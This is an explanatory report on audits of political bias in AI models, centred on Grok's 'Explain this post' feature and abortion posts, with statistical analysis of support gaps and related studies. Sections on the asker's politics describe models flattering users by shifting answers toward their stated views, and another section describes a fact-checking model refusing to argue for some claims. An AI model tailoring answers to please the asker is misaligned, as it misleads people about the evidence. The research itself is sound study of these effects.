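The earlier version of the paper also includes a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. People who read a fact-check by one of the models became better at judging whether the claim was true. The improvement was about as large as in studies of professional fact-checks.

However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to the fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The model's name could therefore change how people receive an answer, which makes their reactions a less reliable measure of whether the answer is balanced. On X, readers always know when Grok is replying, and raters can see that a note came from an AI.

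## Whether AI explanations take the side of the post

People who press "Explain this post" may not notice if the explanation also argues for the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how often Grok's explanations did this with posts about abortion. The explanations supported the post far more often than they opposed it, whether it was pro-life or pro-choice, but they supported pro-life posts more often. Most of the difference between the two sides disappeared when the researchers deleted one line from the instructions that X gives the model.

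### How the researchers recreated the button

The researchers prompted Grok 4.1 Fast through xAI's API, using the template that X has published for the feature and inserting the address of one post at a time. They let the model search both X and the web.

Tsirtsis and colleagues took the posts from a 2016 dataset of tweets labelled by stance. They used only abortion posts that were still on X, with at most one from each account and equal numbers from each side, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's answers vary between attempts, so they requested five explanations of each post. Each explanation had three bullet points, and they counted each bullet point as one claim, which gave 585 claims per side.

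GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then labelled every claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. Its input included the claim and 15 labelled examples showing the boundaries between the labels, but not the post. A claim counts as supporting the post if the two have the same stance on abortion.

| Grok's claims | Pro-life posts | Pro-choice posts |
|---|---|---|
| Support the post | 54% | 35% |
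| Neutral | 42% | 55% |
| Oppose the post | 4% | 10% |

The 54% comes from ThePrint's *AI favors gun control, legalisation of marijuana, and feminism, finds Oxford study* (2026) because the paper's text says only that a majority of claims supported the pro-life posts. The neutral shares are the remaining percentages.

The raw support gap is therefore 19 percentage points in favour of pro-life posts. The gap is between shares of claims, not shares of posts, so it doesn't mean that 54% of pro-life posts got a supportive explanation.

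Some coverage overstated the result. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words*, citing the Guardian, reported that Grok consistently gave context more favourable to pro-life arguments when explaining a pro-choice post. In fact, claims supporting the post outnumbered opposing ones by more than three to one on pro-choice posts, though Grok supported pro-life posts more heavily, by more than 13 to one.

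Individual explanations can also oppose the post. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, complained that Grok had wrongly disputed a post about how many abortions Planned Parenthood performs. That complaint is consistent with the audit, in which about 23 of the 585 claims on pro-life posts opposed the posts. But a single explanation can't show which side Grok supports more often.

### The margin of error

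If all the claims were independent of one another, the standard error of the gap would be:

√[(0.54 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 585] = 0.029

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gap would be between 13 and 25 points. But 15 claims about the same post are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. If a post cites a statistic that Grok can easily confirm, most of the 15 will probably be supportive. The effective number of claims per side is:

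585 ÷ (1 + 14r)

Here r is the correlation between claims about the same post. It is 0 if the claims are unrelated and 1 if all 15 always get the same label, in which case the effective sample size is 39 per side, the number of posts.

| Correlation between claims about the same post | Support gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 13 to 25 points |
| 0.4 | 19 points | 5 to 33 points |
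| 1 | 19 points | −3 to 41 points |

To deal with this, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for similarity between claims about the same post and between claims in the same explanation. They estimated the support gap at 24 points, with an interval from 9 to 38, about as wide as the one in the table's middle row. The estimate may be higher than the raw 19 points because it describes a typical post, not an average over all posts. They also found a small gap in opposition, with explanations contradicting pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by 4 points (1 to 8).

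So the gap is probably real for posts like these, but it could be modest or very large. Asking Grok for more explanations of the same posts would hardly narrow that range. With a correlation of 0.4, increasing the explanations per post from five to 50 would reduce the margin of error only from 14.4 points to 13.8, whereas doubling the number of posts would reduce it to about 10. A margin of 5 points would require about 320 posts per side.

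### Errors in the labels

These intervals don't account for errors in GPT-5.4's labels, and Tsirtsis and colleagues don't report checking those labels against human ones. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, did check a similar judge, Google's Gemma-3-27B, on texts that AI models had written in response to politicians' posts. Gemma labelled the stance correctly in 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments. An AI judge could therefore easily get between a tenth and a fifth of its labels wrong.

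If the judge makes the same errors on both sides, the gap looks smaller than it is. Suppose it recognises 90% of the supportive claims and mistakes 5% of the other claims for supportive ones. If the true shares were 60% for pro-life posts and 40% for pro-choice posts, it would report:

Pro-life posts: 60% × 0.90 + 40% × 0.05 = 56%

Pro-choice posts: 40% × 0.90 + 60% × 0.05 = 39%

The true gap of 20 points would shrink to 17. In general:

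measured gap = true gap × (share of supportive claims recognised − share of other claims mislabelled)

Errors of this kind can't create a gap where none exists. With these error rates, a measured gap of 19 points would mean a true gap of about 22.

If a judge makes different errors on each side, it can produce a gap where none exists. The audit reported 54% support for pro-life posts and 35% for pro-choice posts, but a judge could produce those figures even if Grok really supported both kinds of post with 49% of its claims. It would reach 54% if it recognised every pro-life claim and also labelled 10% of the other claims pro-life. It would reach 35% if it recognised only 72% of the pro-choice claims and never mislabelled the others as pro-choice.

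The judge's errors would have to be very lopsided to do this. The judge couldn't see the post, so if it tended to mislabel neutral claims as pro-life, it should have done so on pro-choice posts too. But it labelled only 10% of the claims on those posts pro-life, so its rate of such mistakes was probably no higher than 10%, unless the neutral claims on the two kinds of post were quite different. Even at that rate, it would also have had to miss more than a quarter of the pro-choice claims and none of the pro-life ones.

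The 15 examples could bias the judge toward one side. One of the five anti-abortion examples appears twice, so the judge saw only four different ones. The distinction between a neutral fact and one that supports a side is also subtle. In the examples, a study that found higher anxiety after abortions counts as anti-abortion, a review that found fetal pain unlikely before the end of the sixth month counts as supporting abortion, and the statement that there is significant debate about when a fetus can feel pain counts as neutral.

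These labels record which side a claim helps, not whether it is true. Every supportive claim in the audit could be accurate, and the gap could come entirely from which facts Grok included.

### What happened without one instruction

A more basic objection to the 19-point gap is that the pro-life posts may have been easier to support. Perhaps more of them cited evidence, while more of the pro-choice posts were jokes or insults. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not match the posts on accuracy, evidence or tone, so the gap alone doesn't show that the AI's support depended on a post's stance.

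The researchers got around this problem by repeating the whole procedure four times on the same posts, each time leaving a different guideline out of the instructions. Besides the guidelines on relevance and scientific evidence, X's template has one against stating the obvious and one that reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.)

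The guideline about mainstream narratives accounted for most of the gap. Including it raised the support gap by 20 points (11 to 28) and the opposition gap by 5 points (2 to 8). It led to more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. The guideline about relevance led to more neutral claims and the one about scientific evidence led to fewer, but neither significantly widened the gap between the two sides.

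This is much stronger evidence than the raw gap because the posts stayed the same. Suppose an annotator in the bypass town backs 60% of posts for the road and 35% of posts against it. The road's supporters may have cited better surveys. But if someone deletes a line from the annotator's instructions and the figures become 42% and 38%, the surveys can't explain the change, because the posts cited the same ones both times.

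The test also addresses much of the concern about the labels. If GPT-5.4 had produced the gap by misreading claims, it should have produced a similar gap with or without the guideline. The test's estimate is also more precise, with an interval spanning 17 points compared with 29 for the gap itself, partly because comparing each post with itself removes much of the variation between posts.

The test identifies a cause of the gap but doesn't show which version of the instructions is fairer. A defender of X could argue that Grok normally relies on sources that favour abortion rights, and that the guideline corrects for this. If the pro-life posts had better evidence, the version with almost no gap would be the biased one. Settling this would require judging the evidence in each post, which the audit didn't do. The defence is still awkward, because the guideline calls for objectivity and doesn't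 mention abortion or either side, yet in practice it helped one side and hurt the other. Someone reading the three bullet points would have no way of knowing about this effect.

In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the paper, attribute the imbalance to the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. This is reasonable, but they removed the whole line at once, so the word "based" may also have contributed. They could separate the two effects by deleting one phrase at a time. A smaller gap may also remain without the line. The estimates imply a gap of about 4 points, and with only 39 posts per side, even a 10-point gap could easily fail to reach significance.

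X did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment on the study, according to Christian Daily International.

### Earlier and later versions of Grok

The New York Times had used a similar method in 2025 to examine Grok's public chatbot. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper's reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through the programming interface, adding the standing instructions that xAI had used on different dates. Because the questions stayed the same, they couldn't have caused the changes in Grok's answers.

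Some of Grok's answers changed a great deal. With the instructions from May, it did not name either the American left or right as more violent since 2016. In June, Elon Musk said it was "parroting legacy media" on the subject and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it named the left as more violent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had also instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

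By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left. According to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), most of the answers that moved left were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because there were only 41 questions and the model's answers vary.

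On abortion, the two tests had opposite results. Instructions to distrust the media accompanied a leftward shift in the chatbot's answers, while an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives moved explanations of posts towards the pro-life side. The different versions of Grok or the different wording could explain this. The task may matter too, because the model gives its own view in a survey, whereas a post already contains a position that it can support or dispute. Whatever the reason, nobody can safely predict how an instruction will affect explanations from how a similar one affects survey answers.

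The results could also become outdated quickly. xAI changed Grok's instructions on 11 July and restored an earlier set on 15 July. Musk has said that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", but xAI could pursue those aims with many different instructions.

Nobody has published a repeat of the abortion audit with a later model. Some evidence suggests that newer versions of Grok strongly favor one party, at least when pressed. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans, and OpenAI chooses Democrats"), a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Researchers asked two models whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%.

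The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and the company behind Grok did not comment in time for publication. A forced choice between candidates is weak evidence of how a model explains posts, because a model could favour one party and still explain both parties' posts in the same way. The abortion audit also found that a large gap could depend on one line of instructions.

### Other topics and other models

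The audit covers only abortion, and many posts about abortion express values that no evidence can settle. Climate change would make a useful second topic because scientists agree on the main facts, so supporting a post that denies human-caused warming would usually be an error. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* gives examples of the third version of Grok promoting fringe views on climate. Grok's reply to a reporter attributed the change to steps xAI had taken to make the chatbot "politically neutral", but a chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The article also didn't test Grok on a fixed set of posts, so it can't establish how often Grok promotes these views.

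WorldPOLL, by Osman and colleagues, is the widest comparison of how models respond to other people's posts. It uses 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from each country's ruling bloc and 100 from its opposition. The researchers asked nine models, not including Grok, five multiple-choice questions about each post, such as whether they agreed with it. They also had the models write a reply to the politician and a comment to go with a quotation of the post. They counted a model as supporting or opposing a post only if its answers were reasonably consistent.

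They report results for five countries. In the United States, most models supported the opposition Democrats' posts more often and tended to oppose those of the ruling Republicans. The Russian figures were more extreme:

| GPT-5.6 Luna's stance | Posts by Russia's ruling bloc | Posts by Russia's opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 4% | 42% |
| Oppose | 17% | 2% |

The support gap is 38 points in favour of the opposition, with a margin of error of about 10 points. It would be odd to call this bias without reading the posts, because a politician who defends the invasion of Ukraine and one who calls for peace are not making comparable claims. WorldPOLL has no test that keeps the posts fixed and changes something else. It also prompts models for their own view, whereas the explanation button prompts them for context.

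WorldPOLL shows that some models agree with almost everybody, which matters when interpreting the abortion audit. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any political group's posts in the five countries, and EuroLLM supported every group's posts more often than it opposed them. Grok's explanations may have a similar tendency, since they supported posts from both sides more often than they opposed them. A model with this tendency can have a support gap of zero while giving readers little help in judging any post.

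A model's stance can also depend on how researchers ask for it. In a check of 2,000 posts, Gemma-3-12B took a consistent position across its multiple-choice answers, reply and comment for only 714. Two people examined 30 of the inconsistent cases, each with three labels, and found only three errors by the judge among the 90 labels. More often, the model had agreed or disagreed only weakly, or had responded to a side issue instead of the post's main claim. The abortion audit used a single format, although it was the one that X's users see.

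Other AI models can lean the opposite way from Grok when they edit a post instead of explaining it. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and feminism and less favourable to atheism. Gemma-3-12B turned 16.6% of anti-abortion posts into ones that an automatic classifier labelled as supportive of abortion, but did the reverse with only 1.7% of supportive posts. Gemma's lean on abortion also depended on its instructions. It weakened and could reverse when the researchers told the model that it held conservative views. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, likewise found that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

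Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how such nudges might spread. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the AI-edited opinions of the people they follow. The same nudge recurs every time people post, so its effects can accumulate. In the simplest version, where everyone is equally stubborn and gives and receives the same total influence, the long-run change in average opinion is:

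one-off nudge × (1 − s) ÷ [1 − m(1 − s)]

Here s is the weight people give to their original view, and m is the weight an edited post gives to the writer's opinion rather than the AI's preferred position. If s is 0.2 and m is 0.9, the long-run change is about 2.9 times the original nudge. In simulations on a real Twitter network, it was up to 8.9 times the nudge. Both figures come from a model of opinion. Nobody has measured whether pressing "Explain this post" changes anyone's mind.

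### What people would have written

Even a well-measured gap doesn't show whether human annotators would have done better. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) comes closest to answering that, because it has a human-written text for every AI-written one. It compares biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, using 1,162 pairs from February 2026 and 1,614 from November.

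An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's "lean" is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average, so their text was more favourable than what human editors had written. The lean of Democratic biographies changed by only 0.001 on average.

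Koch and Posztos don't interpret this as favouritism towards a party. They compared the lean of the biographies of 1,022 politicians with an ideology score based on votes in Congress, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The lean rose with the score on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia (0.437 per unit, compared with 0.210). The researchers conclude that Grokipedia widens the political gap between biographies of liberals and conservatives, and suggest that the model may describe politicians as their supporters would.

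Their own formula suggests that this is only part of the explanation:

shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The shift is 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of 0.5 and 0.05 to the left for a liberal with a score of −0.5. If Grokipedia had only stretched the spectrum around its midpoint, the two shifts would be equal in size. The constant, 0.067, moves everyone to the right and cancels out the stretching at a score of about −0.3. This could mean that Grokipedia leans right, or that Wikipedia leans left and Grokipedia less so, because a human baseline isn't necessarily neutral.

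Musk's America PAC, a political spending group, had spent money in the races of 27 of the Republicans, but there was no evidence that their biographies shifted more than those of comparable Republicans. The shift was 0.172 for these 27 and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races, a difference well within the margin of error.

The study's main weakness, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that its classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. In their accounts of Ohio Governor Mike DeWine signing an abortion ban, Wikipedia only reported the signing, while Grokipedia introduced him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly written by a supporter of conservatives, but DeWine's critics could have described him the same way. The labels in the abortion audit have the same problem, because a plain fact can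 count as support.

Nobody has collected human explanations of the 78 abortion posts, and existing annotations can't replace them, because professional fact-checkers seldom confirm the claims they check and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Researchers would have to hire people with different politics to explain the same posts in three bullet points, then have judges label the claims in both these explanations and Grok's without knowing who wrote them. If the human writers also supported the pro-life posts about 19 points more often, the most likely reason for the raw gap would be the posts. The researchers could then give some of the writers the line about mainstream narratives to see whether people respond to it as Grok did.

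## Whether context changes with who posts or who asks

Deleting one line from Grok's instructions showed what that line did, because the posts stayed the same. In a counterfactual swap, researchers likewise keep the words of a post fixed, change only its author or the person asking about it, and compare the results. The post's content can't explain any difference, so a swap avoids the main objection to matched topics, that the two topics may not be equivalent.

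### One swap, step by step

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether AI models doubt a post more when its author has a lower-status job. One post made a claim that PolitiFact rated false: "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar." They attached it to an invented profile of a 74-year-old in Minneapolis who was born in India and graduated from Ohio State. They made four copies that differed only in the job, and for each one asked the model whether the claim was true or false.

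Where they could, they recorded the probability the model gave to "false", not just its one-word answer, because a small difference may not change the answer. With invented figures, the results for one post might be:

| Job in the profile | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|
| Line cook | 62.0% |
| Warehouse lead | 61.6% |
| Accountant at a regional firm | 61.2% |
| Vice-president at a logistics company | 61.0% |

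The average is 61.8% for the two lower-status jobs and 61.1% for the two higher-status ones, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. The researchers averaged the gap over hundreds of posts because a gap on a single post could be due to chance.

The researchers also varied the poster's star sign, pet and favourite colour to measure how much a model reacts to details that can't matter. Training sometimes changed a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji as much as its reaction to the poster's job. A gap of zero could also mean that the model had ignored the profile. To check for this, the researchers gave some accounts two earlier posts rated false, which should make a model's response more sceptical if it uses the profile.

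### The author's party and country

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Each statement had one version without a party name and four that each named a party, so that "We stand for" became "We Greens stand for" or "We Social Democrats stand for". Four models from OpenAI and Meta labelled each version's attitude to immigration as positive, neutral or negative.

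Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement "positive", and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it "negative". Naming the centre-left and centre-right parties had smaller effects in the same directions. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. In a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten people labelled the same statements, and only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected their labels. On a second set of statements, mostly about less divisive subjects, the models did not treat the parties differently.

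These models labelled attitudes rather than judging truth, but an annotator also has to interpret a post before adding context to it. If the Freedom Party's name leads the annotator to interpret a neutral sentence about asylum procedures as hostile, it may rebut something the author didn't write.

The author's country can have a larger effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. They presented each statement without an author and with nine different attributions, which gave 192,000 ratings. Without an author, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of models. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese,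 at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

Other examples suggest that what looks like prejudice against Chinese people has a different explanation. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and give lower scores to statements that depart from it. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, and most differences were much smaller. If their explanation is right, the effect would be strongest for dissenters. In the bypass town, a shopkeeper whose trade association backs the road might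 get less support for a post against it than a stranger would.

### The author's job

AlDahoul and Zaki found that an author's job had much smaller effects. They compared six families of models before and after post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Post-training increased doubt of lower-status authors in only two of them, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, by less than one percentage point in each. Both models had been trained with versions of Tülu-3, an openly published recipe. Meta's own post-training of the base model used for Tülu-3 70B did not have this effect, so the recipe seems to be the cause.

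The researchers also looked at how the change happened inside OLMo-2. The author's job was equally easy to detect in the model's internal activity before and after training, so training had not made the model more sensitive to it. But a lower-status job pushed the model slightly towards "true" before training and slightly towards "false" afterwards. This reversal hardly affected the verdicts. At every stage, changing the job changed the verdict in about 2% of comparisons. Before training, those changes favoured lower-status authors by a net 0.9 points, and training mostly removed this small advantage, leaving the changes roughly even.

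On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran the job swap on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 800 claims. None showed more doubt about claims from lower-status authors. Six of the models rated how likely each claim was to be false on a scale from 0 to 100, and their confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 0.6 points for lower-status authors. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards these authors.

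This is reassuring about jobs, but Grok was not among the models, and the commercial test didn't vary the author's party. A secondary test of the open models did, pairing nonpolitical claims with profiles that included "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B more doubtful of Republicans relative to Democrats, but it had the opposite effect on OLMo-2 32B. So there is no sign of a universal party effect, and one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's. In live use, Grok and Perplexity's bot rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts. Swapping the authors' party on the same posts would show whether the label contributes to that difference.

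### When the author's identity is relevant

A fair annotator can sometimes take the author into account. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician who wants to "take care of the situation with the immigrants". That could mean helping them or removing them, and knowing the politician's party makes it easier to tell which.

A record of false posts can also be relevant. Suppose 20% of posts by authors with a clean record are false, compared with 40% of posts by authors with a bad one. When an annotator finds evidence about a post, it should update as follows:

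odds that the post is false = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the post were false than if it were true. Odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of 20%.

| Strength of the evidence against the post | Probability false, clean record | Probability false, bad record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
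| 20 | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 2 points |

A poster's record matters most when there is little other evidence. It is therefore a good reason to check a post, but it should have little influence on the verdict once the annotator finds an official document that settles the question. In the commercial test, two earlier false posts raised the six models' ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points out of 100. That seems modest, since the models had only the profile and the post as evidence.

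The record also has to be fair. A simple count of false ratings would penalise famous people, because fact-checkers concentrate on them and seldom confirm claims. Two false ratings mean something different for a senator whom PolitiFact has checked 100 times than for one it has checked twice.

Using the author's party is harder to defend than using the author's own record, even if one party's supporters do post more falsehoods and the same formula could seem to justify it. A careful Republican would have to meet a higher standard because of what other Republicans had posted. The verdicts would also be useless for comparing the parties, because the annotator would have assumed part of the difference it was supposed to measure.

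### The person who asks

A chatbot's answer to a political question can change with the asker's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to questions from political quizzes and opinion surveys. Some prompts began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Others introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat or had no introduction.

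The researchers compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in Pew Research Center surveys. The table covers the 500 questions that divided the parties most, and each range shows the lowest and highest values among the models.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

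When the researchers measured the average distance between the models' answers and each party's, the shift for a conservative Republican was eight times as large as for a progressive Democrat. The difference is smaller when measured by the shares in the table, which shifted by 28 to 62 points for the Republican and 10 to 17 points for the Democrat.

One explanation is that the models already answered like Democrats and had little room to move further left. In support, Törnberg and Schimmel note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. This is limited evidence because there were only six models, and some correlation would be likely anyway because the shift is calculated from the starting position. The models may also have treated the sentence about being a conservative Republican as a request to answer like one. The researchers doubt that this explains everything but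 accept that it probably contributes.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used a more natural approach, running 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a political question. On abortion, the six systems behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. The earlier Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too.

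On climate change and Nazism, five of the systems held the same position with every user, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. This suggests that the asker's politics matter less when the facts are clear, though this may be less true of Grok, the model that answers questions on X.

People can also reveal their politics by stating an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested opinions and identity labels separately on 13 models and found that a model that shifts a lot in response to one doesn't necessarily do so in response to the other. When a user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the two separate shifts added together. A test that changes only the asker's party could therefore miss a model that mostly follows stated opinions, such as "surely this is a lie?"

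A chatbot may also store information about a user from earlier conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same questions about the 2026 midterms and the same search results, and changed only the stored memory. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the cited sources to the right. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media did the same and made the models cite sources of misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points more often. Two readers who ask the same question could therefore get annotations based on different evidence.

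### What an audit from a blank account can miss

Researchers usually audit models without telling them anything about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the model may still infer who is asking, so a blank account is not neutral. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models chose the one Democrats prefer. These results are only suggestive, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

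An audit can mislead even if the blank account really is neutral. Suppose an annotator supports half of the posts on each side of the bypass dispute when it knows nothing about the asker. Otherwise, it supports 70% of the posts that the asker agrees with and 30% of those the asker disagrees with. If 80% of the people asking support the road, and they ask about both sides' posts equally often, the results are:

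Posts for the road: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Posts against the road: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

The audit would find no support gap, but the actual gap would be 24 points. This could matter for Grok's public replies, because the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. An audit would need to test askers from each side and weight the results by each side's share of the feature's users.

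Results from blank accounts are still informative about users who don't reveal their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel also had the models answer a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", and the answers differed little from those for a blank account. The largest difference was less than a tenth of the difference for a conservative Republican on the same questions.

The abortion audit of "Explain this post" measured the support gap without giving Grok any information about the reader. If X passes on details of the reader's account, the gap could be larger for some people and smaller for others. This concern applies less to the effect of the line about mainstream narratives, because Grok had no information about the reader with or without that line.

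### Writing the case for and against a claim

Researchers can also keep a claim fixed and change what they ask the model to do with it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) did this with an automated fact-checking system in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first writes an imagined fact-checking passage about the claim. The system then searches for documents that resemble the passage and bases its verdict on them. For each of 500 claims, the researchers ran the system with a passage supporting the claim, one refuting it and one presenting both sides.

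The model refused at least once to write in support of 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write against only two. For example, it would not write a passage supporting the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Many of these refusals may have been sensible, because most of the claims were probably false. The standard version of the system rejected two-thirds of them. But a fact-checker that can't state the case for a claim may also miss evidence for a surprising claim that is true. The researchers didn't compare political sides, so the refusals are not evidence of party bias. They could produce such a bias if one side's claims more often concerned subjects the model avoids.

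The passages strongly affected which documents the search returned. On average, only 42% of all the documents returned for a claim using supporting or refuting passages appeared in both searches. Yet the share of each verdict hardly changed. With supporting passages, the share of claims the system judged "supported" rose from 28.4% to 32.4%, and with the other passages no verdict's share changed by more than a percentage point. Some individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. An explanation on X might also be less stable than a verdict because it shows readers the selected evidence, so two explanations could reach the same conclusion but mention different facts.

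### What swaps cannot detect

An annotator can pass every swap of authors and still favour one side of the argument. Suppose both sides in the bypass town post equally accurate and well-sourced claims, and the annotator supports the following shares of them:

| | Author known to support the road | Author known to oppose the road |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for the road | 60% | 60% |
| Posts against the road | 35% | 35% |

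Swapping the poster compares the two columns and shows no difference, because the annotator treats a post the same way whoever wrote it. The bias is between the rows, where posts for the road get 25 points more support than posts against it. Swapping the asker could miss this bias in the same way. It may matter more to readers than bias based on who posted, since most people who post against the road oppose it and would get less support whether or not the annotator knew who they were.

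Researchers could look for this gap by changing the annotator's instructions, as in the test of Grok. They could also reverse the post's stance, but that brings back the problem of unequal evidence.
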